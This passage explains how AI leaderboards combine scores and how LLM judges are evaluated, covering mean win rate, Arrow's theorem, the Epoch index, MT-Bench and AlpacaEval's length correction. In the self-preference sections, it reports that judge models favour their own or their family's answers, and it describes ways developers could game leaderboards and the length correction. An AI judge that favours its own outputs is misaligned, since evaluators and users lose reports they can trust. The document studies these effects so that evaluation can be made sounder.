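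Now two weaker models join the list. C scores 70, 40 and 40, and D scores 75, 42 and 42. Each model has three opponents on three tests, so nine comparisons. A wins all three comparisons on test 1 and two on each of the other tests, seven in total. B loses all three on test 1 and wins all six on the other tests. A now leads B by 78% to 67%, although neither model's scores have changed.

The order flips because both new models scored between A and B on test 1, which increased A's lead there from one win to three. No model scored between A and B on the other two tests, so B still leads by one win on each. Under the mean win rate, the gap between two models on a test depends on how many models scored between them, regardless of the difference in points.

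Another rule is to rank each model by its median, or middle, score. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives a model one point for every model below it on each test, so without ties it produces the same order as the mean win rate. Pairwise majority ranks one model above another if the first scores higher on most of the tests.

| Rule | Leader with A and B alone | Leader of the two after C and D join |
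|---|---|---|
| Mean | A (63.3 to 56.7) | A (63.3 to 56.7) |
| Median | B (55 to 50) | B (55 to 50) |
| Mean win rate | B (67% to 33%) | A (78% to 67%) |
| Borda count | B (2 to 1) | A (7 to 6) |
| Pairwise majority | B (2 tests to 1) | B (2 tests to 1) |

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs HELM, dropped the mean win rate for its new main leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Its reasons were that the mean win rate depends on which models are on the list and that small changes in a test score can reverse ranks (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The changes in rank can be large when models have similar scores. If 21 models are evenly spaced between 70% and 72% on a test, a model that gains one point overtakes about ten others. Its win rate on that test rises by about 50 percentage points, even though one point is less than the standard error of a score on 1,000 questions.

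HELM Capabilities ranks models by the mean of five test scores. The team converts WildBench's ratings from a scale of 1 to 10 to a scale of 0 to 1, but does not correct any scores for guessing. In the first results, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 67.9 points out of 100, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 67.4. Gemini's lead came mainly from a mathematics test, while Claude was the best model on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Correcting for guessing would increase Claude's advantage on GPQA by a third and on MMLU-Pro by a ninth, so it would narrow Gemini's half-point lead.

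The team kept the mean for later leaderboards, including the one described in *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025). HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Why no rule avoids the problem

Voting theory explains why these rules keep running into trouble. If each test is a voter that ranks the models, a leaderboard is an election. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking. If voters may hold any preferences, no such rule can do all of the following:

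- rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does;
- keep the order of two candidates independent of the other candidates;
- avoid giving all the power to a single voter.

Mean win rate fails on independence, as the example with C and D shows. Pairwise majority compares two models without using the others' scores, but it can produce a cycle. If one test ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three tests.

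The plain average is not subject to the theorem because it uses the size of each score and not just the ranking. It therefore depends on the scale, which is why X and Y changed places after rescaling.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off between diversity and stability. A benchmark is diverse if its tests rank models differently, and stable if irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, don't change the order. Benchmarks usually combine several tests for diversity, but the choice of averaging rule can change the order because those tests disagree.

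If A had beaten B on all three tests, no set of additional models could have put B ahead on mean win rate. A would also have had the higher mean score, with or without rescaling, unless the cut-off at chance had produced a tie. Large gains across all tests, like those between the models of 2023 and today's, therefore don't depend on the averaging rule, but a 2-point gain made up of rises on some tests and falls on others may well depend on it.

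### How many tasks it takes to reach first place

A few large gains can lift a whole average, so Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train it on to put it in first place. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

To catch the leader on a mean score, a developer can train on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the total gain covers the gap. Suppose a model scores 50 on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 75. The model needs 24 × 25 = 600 more points. If training on a task raises its score from 50 to 100, 12 tasks are enough to match the leader.

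Under mean win rate, a perfect score is worth no more than a narrow first place. Suppose the same model beats half of the others on every task, while the leader beats 95% of them on average. Each task the model trains on raises its win rate there from 50% to 100%. After k tasks its mean win rate is

(k × 100 + (24 − k) × 50) / 24

which reaches 95% only when k is 22. (This ignores the small loss to the leader as the model overtakes it.)

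These numbers are invented, but the results on real leaderboards were similar. Gordienko and colleagues used the 24 BBH tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,507 models, and the 57 MMLU subjects on HELM, with 22 models. The table gives the median number of tasks or subjects needed:

| Rule | BBH (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
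| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

Mean win rate was clearly the hardest rule to manipulate for a typical model. But a typical model is far from first place, and manipulation matters most among models near the top. On BBH, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough for 0.98% of models to reach first place under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. By this measure, pairwise majority was the hardest to manipulate, followed by mean win rate and then the mean.

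Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for both leaderboards with ordinary optimization software.

The assumptions favour the developer, because training on leaked questions may raise scores less than assumed and can lower them elsewhere. But the assumptions also keep the list of models fixed. On a leaderboard that uses mean win rate, a developer who can add models might gain places by submitting weaker variants like C and D, without training on any test questions.

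The same arithmetic applies to genuine improvements. If a paper claims a general improvement, the share of tests on which the new model beats the control model is a useful check on the average. When only these two models are compared, that share is the mean win rate, and it doesn't depend on any other model's scores.

### Indexes that estimate the difficulty of each test

A plain average only works if every model is run on every test. That is impractical over several years, because old tests become too easy and nobody runs the newest ones on old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating each test's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

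Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its expected score on a test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with a test in place of the opposing model. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

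A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that make the recorded scores plausible. It also estimates how noisy each test is. The tests have no fixed weights, and a test's influence depends on the model. A score of 99% on an easy test barely helps to estimate a strong model's capability, because models with very different capabilities would all score close to 100%. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and publishes a 90% interval around each estimate.

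Choices made before the estimation still matter. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that chance performance scores zero, and uses a model's best score across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. If four settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average. Models that Epoch or others have tested in more settings could therefore have a small advantage.

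The index also reduces many skills to one number. Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate their models' abilities.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a more conventional index, which is a weighted average of scores on its own tests. The weights are easier to understand than Epoch's estimates, but someone has to choose them and revise them whenever the tests change.

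### Comparing scores across versions

Suppose a model averages 70 on an index's old tests and 40 on its new, harder ones. A newer model, tested only on the new version, averages 50. Putting 70 and 50 on the same chart would suggest a decline, but the newer model is 10 points ahead on the new tests, the only ones used on both models. The older model's two scores don't give a reliable rule for converting old averages to new ones, because another model might average 70 on the old tests and 45 on the new ones.

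*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a continuous scale from Artificial Analysis's results. It treats a test as new whenever more than half of the models' scores change between two consecutive records and the median change is at least one point. This gives 40 tests from 33 columns of results, ranging from MMLU in 2024 to tests of AI agents in 2026. A statistical model similar to Epoch's then places all the AI models on one scale, using models that took several tests to link those tests together.

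Epoch does something similar with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by entering its old and revised versions as separate benchmarks. This avoids treating a change in the test as progress by the models. But if few models have been run on both the old and the new tests, the estimated difference in difficulty will be uncertain, and so will any comparison between models run on different versions.

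Epoch estimates everything together, so new results can shift a model's ECI even when its own scores stay the same. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but says it may revisit these reference points. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* mentions that it has also replaced its original statistical method with a Bayesian one. Anyone comparing two ECI values should therefore take both from the same release, because a small difference between values from different releases might come from the update.

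The choice of index seems to matter less for broad patterns. *Frontier Lag* repeated two of its main tests with Artificial Analysis's index in place of the ECI. This was possible for 55% of its 18,574 papers, and both results kept the same direction.

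## Vicuna and MT-Bench: how GPT-4 became the judge, and how well judges agree with people

In early 2023, the most trusted way to compare two chatbots on open-ended requests was to have people judge their answers, which was slow and expensive. GPT-4, released that March, could judge them more cheaply.

LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (30 March 2023) was an influential early example of using GPT-4 as a judge. It introduced Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that a group of university researchers had built by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost around $300. The post reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

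To get this figure, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories. For each question, GPT-4 received two models' answers and scored each from 1 to 10. ChatGPT's scores added up to 693 and Vicuna's to 638, which is 92% of 693.

A ratio of such scores is hard to interpret. By the same calculation, LLaMA-13B reached 74% of Vicuna's quality, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which model it was compared with. Question-by-question counts are easier to interpret. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's as good or better on the other 45%.

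LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, but other researchers soon adopted the method.

### Reversing the order of the answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions twice, once in each order. They instructed GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The order mattered even more with ChatGPT as the judge. Vicuna then won 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

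This is position bias. GPT-4 favoured the answer shown first, and ChatGPT favoured the one shown second. GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, the verdicts conflicted on only 4, and Vicuna won 92.5% of the questions in either order. The order mattered most when the answers were close in quality.

Three members of the team also labelled the 80 comparisons themselves. Each labeller matched the majority label 71.7% of the time on average, while GPT-4 with the original prompt matched it 52.7% of the time. GPT-4 reached 62.5% when it explained its reasoning before scoring and the team averaged three samples with the answers in each order. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each person's own label counted towards the majority. The test is also too small to rank similar methods. Taking six samples without swapping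 the order gave 60.9%, which is lower than 62.5% by only about one comparison.

### MT-Bench

The Vicuna team followed its blog post with a more careful study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The team wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

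Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the pairs too. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of the comparisons, and two people agreed with each other on 81%. These figures are the basis for the paper's main finding, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other.

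GPT-4's agreement with people rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs that were far apart. A new model and its control model are usually close, so 70% is probably the better estimate of how often GPT-4 would agree with people when comparing them.

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question, which should be similar in quality, and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% of cases. Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, because Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but brought its verdicts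 no closer to people's.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems that it could solve. One problem asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280. As a judge, it calculated the three amounts correctly but added them up to $295, the total in one of the answers, and declared that answer correct. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced the number to 6. Having it solve the problem separately and putting that solution in the judging prompt reduced the number to 3.

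### Swapping the order and settling conflicts

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders. The evaluator then needs a rule for conflicting verdicts. Suppose that on 100 prompts, a judge prefers the new model in both orders on 30, prefers the old model in both orders on 20, and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 50. The new model's win rate depends on how the evaluator handles this:

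| Procedure | New model's win rate |
|---|---|
| New model's answer always first | 80% |
| New model's answer always second | 30% |
| One random order per prompt | 55% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points |
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 55% |
| Both orders, conflicts left out | 60% |

Zheng and colleagues count conflicts as ties. They consider random orders acceptable on large test sets, where the extra noise averages out. Both methods stop a fixed order from deciding the result, but they also pull the win rate towards 50%. In the example, the new model won 60% of the prompts on which the judge had a stable preference, but the reported win rate was 55%. After a swap, position bias is therefore more likely to hide a small gain than to create one.

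The judge may also prefer the new model in one order and call a tie in the other, which is a milder conflict. Zheng and colleagues score this as a tie, worth 0.5. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores it as a win, worth 1. Averaging the two verdicts gives 0.75. If judges often call ties, two papers can report different win rates from the same verdicts.

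In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, averaging over both answer orders brings the two judges close together, even though they favoured opposite positions. Vicuna wins 37.5% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge and 42.5% with ChatGPT. But averaging doesn't make an inconsistent judge reliable. ChatGPT's verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 66 of the 80 questions, and a judge that always picks the answer in the same position gives every model 50%.

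A high rate of conflict can't come from random indecision alone. If a judge picks model A with probability p in either order, two independent verdicts differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of open models on 194 prompts, and the verdicts reversed in 55.4% of pairs. For the Gemma 2 judge, the figure was 78.8%. Counting reversals as ties cancels the effect of order, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

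Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a judge's overall conflict rate is a poor guide to its usefulness. In one test, six small models compared pairs of reading passages that teachers had ranked by difficulty. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano for 78%. Yet the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. All six judges were more consistent on passages that were far apart in difficulty, and those pairs largely determine the overall ranking.

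This is reassuring for anyone ranking a wide range of models, but less useful for checking a claimed two-point gain, where the models are close in strength. Brocai and Becker say that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares models of similar strength.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who guess at random will still agree on some comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

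A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose a judge and a person each choose between A and B on 200 pairs, and each picks A half the time. By chance, they would agree on 50% of the pairs. If they agree on 170 pairs, or 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Now suppose each picks A on 180 of the 200 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because both usually pick A. The same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

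Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) used kappa in *Reliability without Validity*, the largest test of judges so far. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed exactly with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48, and that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

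Their explanation is that MT-Bench has three possible labels (A, B and tie), so chance agreement is about one third. But at that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%.

Ties are a more likely explanation. The exact-agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. The 2023 results from Zheng and colleagues allow a rough check, because they report agreement with and without ties. These are the figures for the opening questions, with kappas calculated on the assumption that all labels are equally common:

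| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without ties | 85% | 81% |
| Kappa without ties (chance 1/2) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with ties | 66% | 63% |
| Kappa with ties (chance 1/3) | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Including ties gives GPT-4 a kappa of 0.49, close to the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report for a judge with 85% agreement. On this estimate, correcting for chance accounts for about 15 points of the gap between 85% and 0.48, and ties account for most of the other 22. Results on RewardBench, which has two labels and no ties, fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of the benchmark's labels, which should give a kappa of about 0.89, and the reported value is 0.88.

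Two people agree with a kappa of only about 0.45 on the opening questions of MT-Bench and 0.50 on the follow-up questions, so a judge with a kappa of 0.48 agrees with a person about as well as another person does. Much of the disagreement is over which answers are close enough to call a tie.

This also limits how well MT-Bench can separate strong judges. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench, 0.45 and 0.46. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, they score 0.31 and 0.61. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge based on GPT-4o chose the correct answer 56.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 96.4% of the time in the 2026 tests, although the prompts were different.

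### Judges that repeat their mistakes

Norman and colleagues also reran 17 of the judges on the same items. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet its choices between the two positions were 19 percentage points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points from an even split. Each judge would give nearly the same biased win rate on every run.

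High reliability was expected because the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Several stronger judges had almost no position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points from an even split and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from one, though GPT-5.4 was still 8.3 points off. Norman and colleagues turned off or minimized reasoning in models that can reason before answering, which may have affected the results.

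They found very little verbosity bias, their term for length bias. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. But this figure comes from one judging prompt and doesn't account for the quality of the answers. A judge that favoured padding could still show no correlation if the longer answers happened to be worse. The figure therefore doesn't show how much length affects other tests, such as AlpacaEval.

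### Preference for a judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to show whether judges really prefer their own answers.

A judge that picks its own answer may simply be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. Chen and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

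But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. If a model is wrong in 4 of 100 pairs and always picks its own answer, 96% of its choices are still correct. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

Even the 86% doesn't prove that a judge favours its own work, because a model that gets a problem wrong may also be bad at grading it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own losing answers an average 39.1% probability of being better than the opponent's, compared with about 32% for other models' losing answers. Only the difference of 6.8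 points is evidence of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. The remaining effect was larger in some of the bigger judges. Among the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, the probability they assigned to their own losing answers fell from 41.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 22.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the part due to self-preference rose from −2.3 to 11.9 points.

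Judges can also favour models related to them. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points, 7.6 percentage points more than the 42.1% they got from the other three judges. The Yi judge's scores alone would not have shown this, because it gave Yi's answers, the weakest of the four, about the same share of points as it gave the other families' answers.

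Measured this way, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average was 6.7 points, more than the five points that separate a 55% win rate from an even split. Adding human labels to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two people who provided them agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

Judges probably favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is more predictable to them. They gave words in those answers about twice the probability they gave words in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had reported a similar pattern, with judges' preferences depending more on how predictable a text was to them than on whether they had written it.

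If a new version of a small open model learned from GPT-4's writing, its answers may have become more familiar to GPT-4 as a judge, even though GPT-4 wrote neither of the answers it compares. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations with GPT-4. Its MT-Bench score, for which GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Training instead on all of the roughly 125,000 shared conversations raised MMLU to 47.1%, but MT-Bench only to 6.00.

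Much of the jump from 2.74 was probably a real improvement, because LLaMA-7B had not been trained to answer requests. But the judge gave almost the same score to two models that were ten points apart on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model learned a style from the small dataset that GPT-4 prefers and that people may prefer too.

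## AlpacaEval: correcting a win rate for answer length

GPT-4 usually picks the longer of two answers. Preference optimization often makes a model's answers longer, so it can raise the model's win rate without making the answers better. AlpacaEval, a popular win-rate test for claims about post-training, has corrected for length by default since March 2024. Researchers still use AlpacaEval; for example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, reports both the raw and the corrected win rate.

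### How AlpacaEval 2 computes a win rate

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, such as "How did US states get their names?", and compares each answer with a stored answer from a reference model. In AlpacaEval 2, released in January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge.

According to the test's documentation, *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a program puts the two answers to each instruction into a prompt in random order, and the judge picks the better one with a single token. The program then reads the probability the judge assigned to each choice. If the new model's answer got 70%, the instruction counts as 0.7 of a win. The win rate is the average over all 805 instructions, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own answers. A full run took less than three minutes and cost less than $10.

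The developers randomized the order of the answers from the start but didn't control for length, because people seemed to like long answers too. When two answers clearly differed in length, GPT-4 picked the longer one 68% of the time and crowd workers 64% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of workers on 62.2% of comparisons, only slightly less often than a single worker agreed with the majority of the others (65.7%). Li and colleagues suspect that this pattern reflects how they collected the labels more than a real human preference for length.

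These figures don't prove that the judge was biased, since the longer answers may have been better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested for bias more directly in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same instructions with an extra sentence that asked it either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers beat the model's normal answers 22.9% of the time, and the detailed answers beat them 64.3% of the time. This 41-point range for a single model is far larger than most gains reported in post-training papers.

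### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Nobody can observe this directly, because the model wrote its answers at other lengths. They estimated it with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is that the judge prefers the new model's answer:

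P(new answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ

The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but z now has three parts:

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the gap in general strength between the new model m and the reference model b.
- The length term depends on d, the difference in length between the two answers, and s, the standard deviation of those differences. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 for large positive values and −1 for large negative ones. It is 0.76 when the new answer is one standard deviation longer and 0.96 when it is two standard deviations longer, so extra length has less and less effect. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for this model.
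- The instruction term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the reference model. Its difficulty value, γ, is the same for every model on the leaderboard, while ψ_m − ψ_b measures how strongly difficulty affects this model's results. Without this term, a model that wrote long answers to coding questions, where the reference model happened to be weak, might seem to win because of length.

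Take a single instruction and leave out the instruction term. Suppose the model term is −0.2, so the new model is slightly weaker than the reference model. If φ is 0.8 and the new answer is one standard deviation longer, then

z = −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.41

which gives a 60% chance that the judge prefers the new answer. If the two answers were equally long, d would be 0, the length term would vanish, and z = −0.2 would give 45%. If the new answer were one standard deviation shorter, the formula would predict 31% before the correction and still 45% after it.

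The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all the instructions. Setting the length term to zero removes length as a way to win, so the rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. The regression estimates the effect of length from instructions on which the same model wrote more or less than the reference model. If the model does better with longer answers, after allowing for the difficulty of the instructions, φ is positive.

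The corrected number still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 45% into 55%. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once and keep it fixed, then fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores, whereas it could under HELM's mean win rate.

### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues repeated the test of concise and detailed answers with the corrected win rate. These are some of the results, in percent:

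| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to about 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, though the reduction was larger relative to its scores, which rose after the correction. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since asking for brevity can make a model leave out something important. Still, asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its corrected win rate by 5 points without any training, which is more than many new training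 methods gain.

The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. A Snorkel model that Dubois and colleagues list as using DPO, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, fell 8 places. Its raw win rate of 34.9% was ahead of Claude 3 Opus's 29.0%, but after the correction Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Open models trained on preferences generally lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's length bias.

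Dubois and colleagues checked whether the new order was better by comparing it with Chatbot Arena's ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. They tested the rise with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data. The p-value was 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The formula for rank correlation shows how much disagreement is left. If d is now the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

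correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means a model's two ranks typically differ by about 3.8 places (the root mean square), and 0.98 means about 2.2 places. The corrected test is therefore good at separating strong models from weak ones, but it can easily reverse the order of two closely ranked models, such as a new model and its control.

Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard for removing length bias, because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, length influences its voters as well.

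### When the regression gets it wrong

The correction assumes that the effect of length follows one particular curve and has the same strength on every instruction. But a second paragraph may greatly improve a travel plan and add nothing to an answer about the capital of France. With a single φ per model, the regression can only estimate an average effect.

The correction also needs both long and short answers from the same model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Suppose a model always writes much more than the reference model, so that tanh is close to 1 on every instruction. A model term of −0.2 with a φ of 0.6 then gives the same z as a model term of 0.2 with a φ of 0.2, and both predict a raw win rate of 60%. But the corrected win rate is 45% in the first case and 55% in the second, and we can't tell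 from the verdicts which is right. The paper describes a suspected case among its own results. After fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, a model wrote 1,883 more characters per answer, and its corrected win rate looked too high compared with its score on a benchmark with known answers.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions at five lengths. Its normal answers, which served as the reference, averaged 364 words.

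| Requested length | Average length | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 words | 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 words | 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 words | 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 words | 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 words | 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works fairly well up to 800 words, with the raw win rate rising by about 50 points and the corrected one by about 10. For the longest answers, the raw win rate falls by 4 points, perhaps because the answers became repetitive or inconsistent, but the corrected win rate falls by 18. Nearly all of these answers were probably longer than the reference answers, so the regression had little data for estimating how they would do at equal length.

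Developers could exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the reference answers and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to short length and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%. To limit this, AlpacaEval penalizes large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the regression first attributes poor results to the model itself. With the penalty, the corrected win rate was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

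Less extreme changes in length can also affect the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to follow word limits. The model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the limits in the prompt.

### Does extra length deserve credit?

Even with a perfect estimate, it would be unclear whether a fair comparison should ignore length, because longer answers often contain more information. Hu and colleagues showed that the judge didn't reward length alone. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times, the result lost to the single copy more often than it won.

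Removing the effect of length can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier experiments on reward models, which score answers during training. Two methods of reducing the influence of length made these models worse at predicting human preferences overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a narrower goal, that length should make no difference when correctness is the same. School mathematics problems are useful for testing this because both short and long solutions can be correct. Most AlpacaEval instructions have no such check for correctness, so it is hard to separate useful content from padding in a longer answer.

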